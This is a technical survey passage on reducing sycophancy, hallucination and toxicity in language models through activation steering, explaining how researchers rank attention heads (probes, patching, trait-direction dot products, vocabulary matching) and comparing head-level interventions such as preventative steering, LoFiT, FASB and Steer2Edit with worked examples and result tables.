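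Adding a flattery vector v during fine-tuning can prevent the model from learning flattery, because fine-tuning changes the weights only in ways that reduce the loss. Suppose the training answers require a component of 5 along v, and the model starts with a component of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they supplied the other 4. If the developer adds 4v during training, the component is already 5, so producing more flattery wouldn't reduce the loss. When the developer removes the 4v at the end, the component returns to about 1. If the developer had added only 2v, the weights would have changed to supply the other 2. The model could also learn flattery along directions that v doesn't cover.

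Preventative steering uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss, with no target for the activations, and changes the same weights that fine-tuning would have changed anyway. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, relate the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. A model can learn either the narrow task or a general change of character from such data. If the steering vector already supplies the change of character, the weights may learn only the task.

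Tang and colleagues tested this with data chosen to teach sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 percent. They then repeated the fine-tuning while adding the vector at a single layer, about halfway to three quarters of the way through the model. At the highest strength, the finished models had these trait scores:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
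|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Preventative steering reduced the undesired traits but usually left most of each in place. Only sycophancy in Llama fell by a large amount, and hallucination in the same model barely changed. This was a hard test because the training data consisted of examples of the trait. The method might work better on a dataset with only occasional flattery.

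Chen and Arditi recommend the method because it preserves MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues also found these scores almost unchanged, but the models' refusals changed a lot. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 61.0 to 22.0 percent in Llama and from 91.2 to 6.3 percent in the larger Qwen model. The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. The sycophancy vector had mixed effects. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts on another test, XSTest, rose from 42 to 59 percent, while the HarmBench result stayed at 48 percent.

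Inoculation prompting applies the same logic by adding an instruction that asks for the undesired behaviour during training, then removing the instruction afterwards. One risk is that the model learns to show the behaviour whenever the instruction is restored. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* found that restoring the instruction produced less sycophancy after preventative steering than after inoculation prompting.

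### Compared with steering at run time

Wehner and colleagues note that a fixed steering vector adds almost no computation to running a model, so training saves little by comparison. Its practical advantage is that a trained model works in any software that can run the original, but adjustments are slow. A developer can try a new strength of run-time steering by changing one number, whereas Tang and colleagues had to fine-tune a separate model for each strength of preventative steering.

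Fine-tuning a layer changes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, while steering shifts the whole stream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that each method can therefore express functions that the other can't, and that training both together achieved better results on real datasets than training either alone.

Run-time steering is easier to reverse than training. A developer can undo LoRRA or circuit breakers by removing the adapters or restoring a saved copy of the weights. Preventative steering leaves no separate component to remove, so the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning without the vector. A change that is hard to reverse can be useful when a company publishes a model's weights, since users can't simply leave out the intervention.

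The methods also differ in how visible their failures are. Excessive run-time steering often produces visibly broken text. A circuit breaker can also garble the text when it activates, and Zou and colleagues found that the model's activations then change sharply from layer 10 onwards, so a monitor could detect the change and show the user a refusal message. If the circuit breaker doesn't activate, the harmful answer may be fluent. Preventative steering can also fail without garbling the text. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the text remained coherent while most of the unwanted trait survived.

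A change that works at first may also wear off. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines steering written permanently into a model's weights. Later fine-tuning could bring back much of the old behaviour, yet it reversed only 0.4 percent of the edit on average, and never more than 2 percent. Most of the changes it made along the edited direction were nearly at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit. A developer who inspected only the weights would therefore find the edit still in place, even if the old behaviour had returned.

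## How are the attention heads behind a behaviour found?

A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about a thousand attention heads, and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model has 6,080. A developer who wants to change only the heads behind flattery needs a score to rank them all, and then must decide how many of the top heads to steer. Researchers have used four different scores, which measure how accurately a probe can detect the behaviour from a head's output, how the model's answer changes when another output replaces the head's output, how much the head adds to the behaviour's steering vector, and how closely the head's output matches relevant words.

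### Probes

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on every head of LLaMA-7B. Let x be the head's short output vector, before the output matrix multiplies it, and θ a vector of learned weights of the same length. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

where p is the estimated probability that an answer is true. With θ = (1, −2) and x = (2, 0.5), the dot product is 1 and p is 0.73, so the probe classifies the answer as true. The head's score is the probe's accuracy on examples that played no part in its training.

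The examples came from TruthfulQA, which yields 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer. The researchers ran the model on each pair and recorded every head's output at the last token. They used four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for scoring. Many heads scored no better than chance, but a few in each layer scored much better, mostly in the early and middle layers.

This method takes little compute, because the model runs only once per example and the probes are tiny. It also works with little data. Li and colleagues needed only 81 questions to choose their settings. They chose the number of heads to steer, 48 of the model's 1,024, by trial and error and have no theoretical argument for it.

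Steering only the top heads worked better than steering all of them. At the best strength for each method, the combined score was 42.3 percent for the top heads and 35.4 percent for all heads. Li and colleagues also trained one large probe on all the heads and steered the individual numbers it weighted most heavily. This scored 39.2 percent but did much more damage, raising the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 4.01, compared with 2.41 when whole heads were selected. The comparison of methods doesn't include randomly chosen heads, so some of the gain may come from steering fewer heads.

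The large probe was only slightly more accurate than the probe on the best single head, at 84.4 percent compared with 83.3 percent. A probe can therefore learn from that one head most of what it can learn about truth from a thousand, so accuracy alone is weak evidence about which heads the model uses.

### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching tests directly whether a head affects the answer. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, apply it to whole responses. For sycophancy, they used pairs of prompts in which the user shares a haiku, says either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. The model praises the poem in the first case and criticises it in the second. The researchers then ran the model on the "love" prompt again, but replaced one head's output with what the same head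 had produced on the "hate" prompt. The head's score is

score = log P(critical response) − log P(flattering response)

with both probabilities computed on the "love" prompt after the replacement. Suppose the two log-probabilities are normally −60 and −50, a difference of −10. If patching head A changes them to −56 and −52, its score is −4. If patching head B changes them to −60 and −50.5, its score is −9.5, so head A ranks higher. The formula doesn't subtract the original −10, but this is the same for every head and so doesn't affect the ranking.

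The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score uses all of the roughly 128 tokens in each response. Earlier methods mostly relied on one or a few tokens. That works for a multiple-choice answer, but flattery in a critique may be spread over several sentences.

The method needs only 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour, and the model itself writes the responses. But the two prompts in a pair should be nearly identical, and they have to produce clearly different behaviour. Patching also takes a lot of compute. With 1,024 heads, 50 pairs and two responses per pair, it requires 102,400 runs of the model.

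Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes as each number in the head's output changes. If g is the gradient and z the head's output, then

estimated change in score = g · (z on the "hate" prompt − z on the "love" prompt)

With a gradient of (0.5, −1) and a difference of (4, 1), the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every head. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, presumably a misprint, since that would rank the most useful heads last. The approximation assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the head's output. It usually agrees well with real patching, though less so in the first and last layers.

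The haiku test is limited as a test of sycophancy because the response to the "hate" prompt is also sycophantic. The model criticises the poem because the user dislikes it. Patching may therefore find the heads that carry the user's opinion to the answer, and steering them may make the model agree with an opinion the user doesn't hold. This would reduce flattery without making the model more honest.

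### Patching compared with probes

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also compared five ways of choosing heads: patching, its gradient approximation, the probes from Li and colleagues, knockouts, which set a head's output to zero instead of replacing it, and random choice. They used SOLAR 10.7B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B on three tasks: making the model less sycophantic, making it refuse harmless requests, and making it answer in verse.

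For each model and task, they combined every ranking with three ways of steering, 12 proportions of heads from 1 to 100 percent, and ten strengths, for 16,200 settings in total. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses, and a response counted as a success only if it got top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. The judge agreed with a human on 82 to 95 percent of examples, depending on the criterion.

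Average success was 0.40 for both patching and its approximation, 0.34 for probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for knockouts. These figures conceal large differences between the ways of steering. The researchers either added a difference of means to each head's output, overwrote the output with a multiple of its average on the contrasting prompts, or trained a small transformation of it. Averaging their results over the three models and three tasks gives:

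| Heads chosen by | Adding a difference of means | Overwriting | Trained transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Gradient approximation | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Knockouts | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Random choice | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Patching has a clear advantage over probes when the steering uses a difference of means, and did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. With the other two ways of steering, it was only slightly better on average. The gradient approximation did about as well as real patching throughout, so there seems to be little reason to use the extra compute that real patching needs.

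Probes gave the best of the five rankings in 5 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method. Three of these involved overwriting, and their margins were large: 0.45 against 0.20 for verse in Qwen, 0.33 against 0.13 for verse in SOLAR, and 0.61 against 0.46 for sycophancy in SOLAR. This is surprising because patching also overwrites the head's output, so it should be a good guide to the effect of overwriting. The other two were for refusal in OLMo, with 0.58 against 0.55 using a difference of means and 0.31 against 0.24 using the trained transformation.

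Overall, knockouts did worse than choosing heads at random, but better than probes with a difference of means. A knockout identifies heads that are necessary for the model's original response. A head necessary for praise may not be able to produce criticism, which could explain why overwriting such heads worked badly.

The averages include many settings that no developer would choose, such as the highest strength on every head, so they measure how well each ranking works across good and bad settings. The best settings did much better. For sycophancy, adding a difference of means to 1 percent of SOLAR's heads or 2 percent of Qwen's succeeded on every prompt. But the researchers had used these 50 prompts to choose the heads, and success on new data was often lower.

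Sycophancy was also a poor test of the rankings, because steering a random 3 percent of the heads could succeed on every haiku prompt. When steering used a difference of means, heads chosen by patching averaged 0.76 on sycophancy and random heads averaged 0.59. On verse, where the choice of heads seems to matter more, the averages were 0.36 and 0.14.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for comparisons of patching with both probes and random heads. These p-values are probably much too small, because the test treats 3,240 settings as separate observations although many share the same model, prompts and ranking. The counts are more informative. Patching scored higher than probes in 18 of the 27 combinations, lower in 6 and the same in 3, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence that patching is usually better.

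### Following the trait direction

Izawa and colleagues rank heads without patching them. They first look for the layer where the behaviour seems to arise, then score the heads in that layer.

To find the layer, Izawa and colleagues computed a difference of means at the input and output of every attention sub-layer and MLP block, then calculated the cosine similarity between these vectors. In Qwen2.5 7B, the trait's direction in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply when the attention sub-layer of layer 20 added its output, and then stayed nearly constant to the end of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sharp turn came at layer 14. The researchers take these sharp turns as a sign that the attention sub-layers at those layers produce the trait.

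A turn could also reflect a general change in how the model processes text, so they averaged activations over responses to 1,000 ordinary questions to check. Llama's average activations showed no sharp turn at the same layer, and Qwen's showed only a weaker version of the pattern. They then steered the output of each sub-layer separately. Only steering the attention sub-layers they had identified strengthened the trait substantially, although for fabrication in Qwen the effective layer was 19 instead of 20.

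For the second step, let cᵢ be the difference of means for head i, after the head's output matrix has converted it to the width of the residual stream. The trait vector v of the whole attention sub-layer is the sum of these contributions, and each head's score is a dot product:

v = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

scoreᵢ = cᵢ · v

Suppose a layer has three heads with contributions (3, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Their sum is v = (3, 2, 2), and the scores are:

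| Head | Contribution | Dot product with (3, 2, 2) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 9 + 0 + 2 = 11 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 0) | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | 0.76 |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | −3 + 0 + 2 = −1 | −0.17 |

The scores add up to 17, the squared length of v, so dividing a score by 17 gives that head's share of the trait vector. Head 1 supplies about 65 percent of it, and head 3 slightly reduces it. A dot product favours heads with long output vectors. A head that contributed (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) would point exactly along v, but its dot product would be only 1.7. Izawa and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with cosine similarity, which ignores length, and found the same heads at the top.

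In Qwen these were heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20, and in Llama heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14. They ranked highest for all six traits tested, which included humour and passion as well as malice and sycophancy. This is why Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. It also means that the ranking doesn't find heads specific to sycophancy. The heads appear to control style in general, and a developer would have to rely on the steering vector to single out the trait. (For fabrication in Qwen, the researchers eventually steered heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19 instead.)

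Interventions mostly supported the ranking. Steering each chosen head on its own strengthened the traits, although the most effective head varied by trait. The researchers then instructed Qwen to show a trait while they set the highest-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, one after another. The trait score dropped sharply, whereas removing random heads had little effect. Since this test covered heads in three layers, it doesn't show that the three heads in layer 20 account for the trait by themselves.

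Ranking the heads takes little extra compute, because it uses the same 200 responses per trait as the steering vector and needs no gradients or extra runs for each head. However, it depends on finding the right layer. Gemma 3 12B had several sharp turns, and steering the attention output worked in at least six layers between 18 and 28. Qwen3 30B-A3B had no sharp turn, and the best layer depended on the trait. In such models, a developer would need to test the layers by steering, which makes the method much less simple.

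### Matching heads to words

In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) score heads by the words they promote, using a method called LocUS (Localized Unembedding Steering). At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix contains one vector per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. A head whose output points along the vector for "brilliant" therefore makes that word more likely, unless later layers undo the change.

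It starts with a list of relevant words. If a word has frequency a in the examples with the behaviour and b in those without it, its relevance is

a × log(a / b)

For instance, if "brilliant" makes up 0.4 percent of the words in flattering answers and 0.1 percent in frank ones, its relevance is 0.004 × log 4, or about 0.0055. Tallini and colleagues removed common words such as "the", then took the 70 most relevant words for each group, about 140 in total. For some toxicity tests, they also deleted overly general words by hand.

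They then ran the model on examples with the behaviour and tried to rebuild each head's output from the vectors of these words. An algorithm adds one word at a time, up to 50, choosing the one that most improves the fit. The words must be the same for all examples, but their amounts can vary. The head's score is the share of its output that the words explain:

score = 1 − (squared length of the error) / (squared length of the output)

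Suppose a head's output is (2, 1, 2) and the word vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The best reconstruction is (2, 1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 2). The score is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56.

LocUS keeps every head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the model's average. This rule selected between 32 and 49 heads in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and between 166 and 186 in the 67-billion-parameter model. The developer doesn't have to choose the number of heads, although the threshold is itself a choice. Tallini and colleagues used up to 512 examples with the behaviour and the same number without it. A complete experiment took about half an hour on one GPU.

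Real scores are much lower than 0.56. In a search for heads behind positive and negative film reviews in DeepSeek 7B, the top head scored only 0.111, and its main words were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series". The next head scored 0.092, with "really", "terrible", "quite", "great" and "wonderful". The top head seems to relate to the subject of the reviews, and only the next one to their sentiment. The developer can see this from the words and edit the list, which is not possible with a probe's weights.

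Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for behaviours that involve a difference in vocabulary. Insults do, and flattery does to some extent. Fabrication is a much harder case, because an invented date looks just like a real one.

### Detecting a behaviour and writing it

Tallini and colleagues distinguish between heads that detect a property and heads that write it into the residual stream. In their tests, probes could read the property from heads in most parts of the network, but only a few heads had a high word score. This is to be expected, because once an early head has added some sign of flattery to the stream, every later head reads the stream and may carry a trace of it.

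If a head's output along some direction is always 0.1 for flattering answers and −0.1 for frank ones, a probe would classify every answer correctly, yet the head hardly changes the stream. A second head might average 6 for flattering answers and 2 for frank ones, but vary so much that a probe often makes mistakes. The first head would rank higher by probe accuracy, although the second contributes 20 times as much to the difference between flattering and frank answers. The second would normally rank higher by the dot-product score from Izawa and colleagues, so that score also measures what a head writes to the stream, though without reference to particular words.

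Tallini and colleagues give this as the reason LocUS suppressed behaviours more strongly than probe-based steering in eight of nine tests. LocUS also beat steering whole layers in eight of the nine. But besides ranking heads differently from the probe method, LocUS restricts the steering vector to the directions of the chosen words. In a fairer comparison, a version without this restriction, steering the same number of heads as the probe method, did better than probes in seven of the nine tests.

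The difference in results between the two rankings was largest for toxicity. In Mistral 7B, steering the heads chosen with probes lowered the toxicity rate from 23.7 percent to 10.2 percent, while steering those chosen with the word score lowered it to 0.3 percent. In DeepSeek 7B, steering the heads chosen with probes raised the rate from 24.1 to 33.2 percent, while steering those chosen with the word score lowered it to 3.6 percent. The results for sycophancy were much closer. In Mistral, the trait score fell from 66.5 to 58.5 with probes and to 59.3 with the word score. In DeepSeek, it fell from 57.0 to 37.4 with probes and to 31.5 with the word score. Neither method reduced sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B.

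Part of the advantage may come from stronger steering. In the toxicity test on Mistral, the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.2 to 13.0 with the heads chosen by the word score, but only to 8.1 with those chosen by the probes. The researchers also chose steering strengths from the published range for the probe method, but from their own range for LocUS. The results are consistent with the distinction between detecting and writing, but they don't isolate its effect.

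The word score can also miss heads that contribute to the behaviour, because it compares a head's output directly with the vocabulary and ignores what later layers do with it. For example, a head in an early layer might carry the user's opinion to the answer, where MLP blocks turn it into praise. The head's word score could be low because its output needn't resemble any word of praise, but patching would detect its effect on the response.

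Neither of these 2026 comparisons includes both patching and the word score, so we don't know which ranking is better for sycophancy. The gradient approximation is probably the safer choice, because it takes the later layers into account and needs little enough compute to run on every head. A developer could then check the top 50 heads with real patching. With 50 pairs of prompts, this takes 5,000 runs, compared with about 100,000 for all the heads.

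## What is done to the heads, and how much finer is it than steering a layer?

Once a developer has a ranking of heads, the simplest change is to add a fixed vector to the outputs of the top few. The developer can also set those outputs to zero, replace them with an average, scale them, or train the heads' weights. Let oᵢ be the short output vector of head i and Wᵢ its output matrix, so that the head normally adds oᵢWᵢ to the residual stream. The changes that leave the weights alone have these effects:

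| Operation | New head output | Change to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset c | oᵢ + c | cWᵢ |
| Zeroing | 0 | −oᵢWᵢ |
| Overwriting with a mean m | m | (m − oᵢ)Wᵢ |
| Scaling by s | s·oᵢ | (s − 1)oᵢWᵢ |

The constant offset is the same whatever the text, but the other three changes contain oᵢ, so they depend on the head's output at that token.

### A constant offset is a restricted whole-layer addition

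An attention sub-layer adds up the contributions of its heads. Since (oᵢ + c)Wᵢ = oᵢWᵢ + cWᵢ, an offset of c to head i gives

new h′ = h + attention(h) + cWᵢ

Adding a constant offset c to the output of head i produces the same later activations as adding cWᵢ to the residual stream just after the attention sub-layer, where Wᵢ is the head's output matrix. Steering a head with a constant offset is therefore a kind of whole-layer steering, limited to the directions that Wᵢ can produce.

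Suppose the stream has four numbers, the head's output has two, and Wᵢ has the rows (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0). On one token the head outputs (1, 2), which adds (1, 2, 0, 1) to the stream. On a second token it outputs (0, 1), which adds (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding an offset of (2, 0) to the head's output changes both contributions by (2, 0, 0, 2). Zeroing the output subtracts (1, 2, 0, 1) on the first token and (0, 1, 0, 0) on the second. No offset to this head can change the third number in the stream, or change the first without changing the fourth by the same amount.

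In a model of width 4,096 with heads of size 128, an offset to one head can change the residual stream only within a 128-dimensional subspace. The effects of offsets to several heads in a layer add together, so with offsets to all 32 heads the developer can choose 4,096 numbers, enough to add any vector to the stream if the layer's full output matrix is invertible.

A constant offset to a head therefore has no advantage of location over a whole-layer addition after attention. If it works better, the reason must be the vector's direction or length. Izawa and colleagues compare, among other options, adding a vector to the attention sub-layer's output and adding one to the residual stream immediately afterwards. For a fixed vector these are the same intervention, so any difference in results must come from the vectors or their strengths. A difference of means computed from the residual stream,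 unlike one computed from the attention output, also includes what earlier layers added.

The equivalence does not hold exactly in some models, including Gemma 3, that normalise the attention sub-layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. In these models, the effect of an offset also depends on the other heads' outputs.

### Zeroing and overwriting

Researchers mostly zero a head to test whether it matters. Izawa and colleagues weakened an instructed trait in Qwen2.5 7B by zeroing heads in layers 20, 15 and 19. Zeroing high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18, where steering had hardly strengthened the trait, had a negligible effect, so a high score within a layer doesn't guarantee that a head is important.

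Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable throughout. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, didn't drop after the heads in layers 20 and 15 were zeroed, but the researchers don't claim the same for layer 19. The IFEval results matter because the trait came from an instruction, so a model that had become worse at following instructions would also show less of the trait.

Zeroing a head is a crude way to suppress flattery. It needs no steering vector or choice of strength, but it removes everything the head contributes. The heads that Izawa and colleagues found seem to control style in general, so zeroing them would probably remove humour and passion too. Zero may also be an unusual output for the head. If its output is normally close to (5, 1), later layers may depend on that constant part.

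Overwriting the output with an average avoids this problem, because the head still contributes a typical value but no longer passes on anything about the current conversation. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this test on a simple form of sycophancy, in which the model answers a question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model concedes. Llama 2 13B wrongly admitted a mistake on nearly every question and abandoned 81 percent of its correct answers.

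The researchers ranked the heads with a variant of activation patching, then overwrote them one by one with their averages on prompts in which the user expressed agreement. The rate of apologising fell from 100 to 18 percent, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 30 to at least 40 percent. The top 64 heads had an average attention score of 0.46 on the user's challenge, compared with 0.15 for the other heads, which fits the idea that the top heads carry the user's objection to the answer.

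### Training only the chosen heads

Training can change what a head attends to and what information it moves, which no fixed vector can do. The two studies that established this approach are from 2024 and use models that are now old.

Chen and colleagues call their method supervised pinpoint tuning. In Llama 2 13B, they trained only the query, key, value and output matrices of the top 64 heads, using the ordinary next-token loss. In the training dialogues, the model keeps its correct answers and corrects its wrong ones. For comparison, they trained all the weights and, separately, LoRA adapters across the network on the same task.

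| Llama 2 13B | Correct answers kept after the challenge | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| Top 64 heads | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| Random 64 heads (average of five runs) | 74.1% | not reported |
| LoRA | 79.7% | 37.9% |

Pinpoint tuning reduced this kind of sycophancy slightly more than full fine-tuning did, without the loss of mathematical ability that full fine-tuning caused. It trained 168 million parameters instead of 13 billion. But tuning random heads produced about four fifths of the improvement, so most of it didn't depend on finding the right ones. LoRA preserved mathematical ability just as well without targeting particular heads, which suggests that the damage came from changing too many weights freely.

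The training also transferred poorly to sycophancy about opinions, since the model had mostly learned not to give way to one particular challenge. On survey questions where the user states a view, the original model agreed with the user 83.5 percent of the time. This fell only to 81.3 percent after pinpoint tuning and 80.7 percent after full fine-tuning.

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, train far fewer numbers. Their method has two steps. It first gives every head a vector of scaling factors A, one for each number in the head's output, and trains these on examples of the task:

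scaled oᵢ = (1 + A) ⊙ oᵢ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A penalty keeps most factors close to zero. LoFiT keeps the heads whose scaling vectors are longest, discards the scaling factors, and trains a constant offset for each remaining head. The finished model therefore uses only offsets, so the equivalence above applies to it.

On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, LoFiT with 32 heads raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 28.4 to 58.1 percent. Inference-Time Intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, reached 33.4 percent with the same number of heads. Most of the difference comes from training the offsets. When Yin and colleagues trained offsets for the heads the probes had chosen, accuracy was 57.1 percent. Trained offsets in random heads gave 46.6 percent, still well above untrained offsets in probe-chosen heads. The choice of heads mattered less in the 13-billion-parameter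 model, where accuracy was 56.7 percent with LoFiT's heads and 54.3 percent with random ones.

Yin and colleagues also trained offsets for all 32 heads of a single layer in the smaller model, choosing the layer with a probe. By the argument above, this amounts to training an unrestricted whole-layer steering vector, with as many trainable numbers as 32 heads spread over the network. The single-layer version scored 52.6 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 58.1 for LoFiT. LoFiT also led by 0.6 and 3 points on the two reasoning tasks in this comparison. Acting at several depths seems to help somewhat, although the probe may have picked a poor layer.

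With 96 heads, LoFiT trains about 12,000 numbers in this model, whereas LoRA trains 4.19 million. The two did about equally well on average across the truthfulness and reasoning tasks. On three other knowledge tests, the chat version averaged 60.0 percent before training on TruthfulQA, 60.5 percent after training with LoFiT, and 58.8 percent after training with LoRA. Yin and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and their tasks had short answers.

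### Steering only when a probe calls for it

A constant offset alters every token, including those in answers that were fine already. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, let probes on the heads decide when to add it. Their method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), works as follows on TruthfulQA:

1. The model generates a token without steering.
2. Probes on 24 heads each estimate the probability that the answer so far is untruthful, and FASB averages the estimates.
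3. If the average p exceeds a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, FASB deletes the last 10 tokens.
4. The model writes them again, and continues from there, with an offset of p times a chosen strength along each probe's direction.

For example, with a strength of 50 and p = 0.6, the offset is 30 times the probe's weight vector. The direction in each head is fixed, so this is still a restricted form of adding a vector to the whole layer, but the offset's size depends on the text.

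Backtracking is necessary because the probes may detect a problem only after the model has begun a false statement. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the combined score for truth and informativeness was 66.5 percent without steering, 76.1 percent with constant offsets and 80.6 percent with FASB. FASB without backtracking scored 62.1 percent, worse than no steering. Adjusting the steering strength to the probes' estimate was less useful. A version without this adjustment scored 82.1 percent on written answers, although it did worse on multiple-choice questions.

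FASB raised the share of truthful answers from 66.8 to 93.9 percent but lowered the share of informative ones from 99.5 to 85.8 percent, so the model avoided some falsehoods by saying less. The combined score obscures this trade-off. Cheng and colleagues didn't test sycophancy. For behaviours like it, the method would need probes that can detect flattery after a few words.

### Editing each component by a different amount

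In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that whole-layer steering treats all components alike, whether or not they are involved in the behaviour. Their method uses the steering vector to decide how to edit the weights of each head and each MLP neuron. It requires no training, and the edited model runs like any other.

Let v be the steering vector for the attention sub-layer, pointing towards the desired behaviour and scaled to length 1. Let a be the component of a head's contribution along v at some token. The edit adds a matrix to the head's output matrix, and its effect simplifies to

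new a = (1 + λ/n) × a

where n is the length of Wᵢv, a fixed number for each head. Everything the head writes at right angles to v stays the same. This is scaling along one direction, so the change depends on the input. A head that writes nothing along v at some token has no effect there that the edit could change.

The factor λ comes from the cosine similarity g between v and the head's average contribution:

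λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / r

A small search over settings determines t and r. With t = 0.3 and r = 0.2, a head with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.4 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.2 gets 0 and stays unedited. Suppose v points towards frankness, and the head with λ = −0.5 has n = 2. The edit multiplies its component along v by 0.75. Where that component was a = −4, towards flattery, it becomes −3. But the edit also weakens the head's output towards frankness elsewhere, reducing a = 1 to 0.75.

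The best edits for refusing harmful requests and for truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads. Shortening a model's reasoning instead required small edits to MLP neurons across many layers. So heads are not the natural unit to edit for every behaviour, though they may be for some undesired ones.

In Llama 3 8B, the edit raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the true answer from 40.3 to 53.1 percent. Average accuracy on three unrelated tests fell from 65.8 to 62.7 percent. When Sun and colleagues had a different judge model label the examples behind the steering vector, the TruthfulQA score was 50.6 percent and average accuracy on the other tests was 66.3 percent, so the trade-off between the two depends noticeably on the labels.

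*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) argues that even one head's output mixes helpful and harmful features. It introduces AUSteer, which steers individual numbers within that output or within an MLP block's activations. Sun and colleagues compared their own method with AUSteer and Inference-Time Intervention on Llama 2 7B Chat. They measured how often the model refused harmful requests under two kinds of attack, and its average accuracy on three ordinary tests. For AUSteer and Inference-Time Intervention, the table gives the setting they chose to represent a reasonable trade-off.

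| Method | What it changes | Refusals | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 96 heads | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer | 100 single numbers in MLP blocks | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Steer2Edit | weights of selected heads and neurons | 88.2% | 28.0% |

AUSteer was better than steering whole heads on both counts, which supports the case for finer interventions. However, each method chose its own components, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a finer intervention from the benefit of choosing better components. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results. Their refusal vector is also rough, because it contrasts refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones, so it partly represents the topic of the request.

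A targeted edit can still harm a model's other abilities. In Llama 2 70B, Steer2Edit raised refusals from 66.6 to 97.0 percent, but accuracy on the ordinary tests dropped from 51.8 to 35.7 percent.

### Counting the numbers

How much finer head-level steering is depends on what it is compared with. The table counts the numbers a developer can choose freely when adding fixed vectors to a model with 32 layers, a residual stream of width 4,096 and 1,024 heads of size 128.

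| Where the vectors go | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
| 42 heads | 42 × 128 | 5,376 |
| One layer | 1 × 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 42 heads, 20 directions each | 42 × 20 | 840 |
| 3 heads | 3 × 128 | 384 |

In Mistral 7B, Tallini and colleagues' method, LocUS, selected 42 heads for toxicity and the same number for sycophancy. Each set involves about 4 percent as many numbers as steering every layer. But much whole-layer steering uses a single layer, which involves slightly fewer numbers than 42 heads. The three heads that Izawa and colleagues target involve far fewer than either.

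The count has to use the heads' short vectors, before the output matrices are applied. Afterwards, each head's offset has 4,096 numbers, but the developer can't choose them all freely because 128 of them determine the rest. Counting all 4,096 for each of the 42 heads would give 172,032, more than for steering every layer.

LocUS reaches 840 by restricting the offset within each head. It takes the vectors of 20 words related to the behaviour and translates each back through the head's output matrix. This gives 20 directions in the space of the head's 128 numbers, the ones that most directly raise or lower the chosen words' scores. LocUS keeps only the part of the offset that can be built from these directions. For flattery, that should remove some accidental differences between the examples, such as length, but it would also remove any part of the behaviour that the words don't capture.

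Changing fewer numbers need not have a smaller effect, because each change can be larger. Tallini and colleagues scale up the head vectors to compensate. They add up the lengths of the vectors that whole-layer steering would add at all layers, do the same for the selected heads' contributions to the stream, and multiply the head vectors by the ratio of the first total to the second. If the totals are 320 and 16, the head vectors become 20 times as long. The same total length is then spread over 42 heads instead of 32 layers, so on average each head adds a vector about three quarters as long as a whole layer's.

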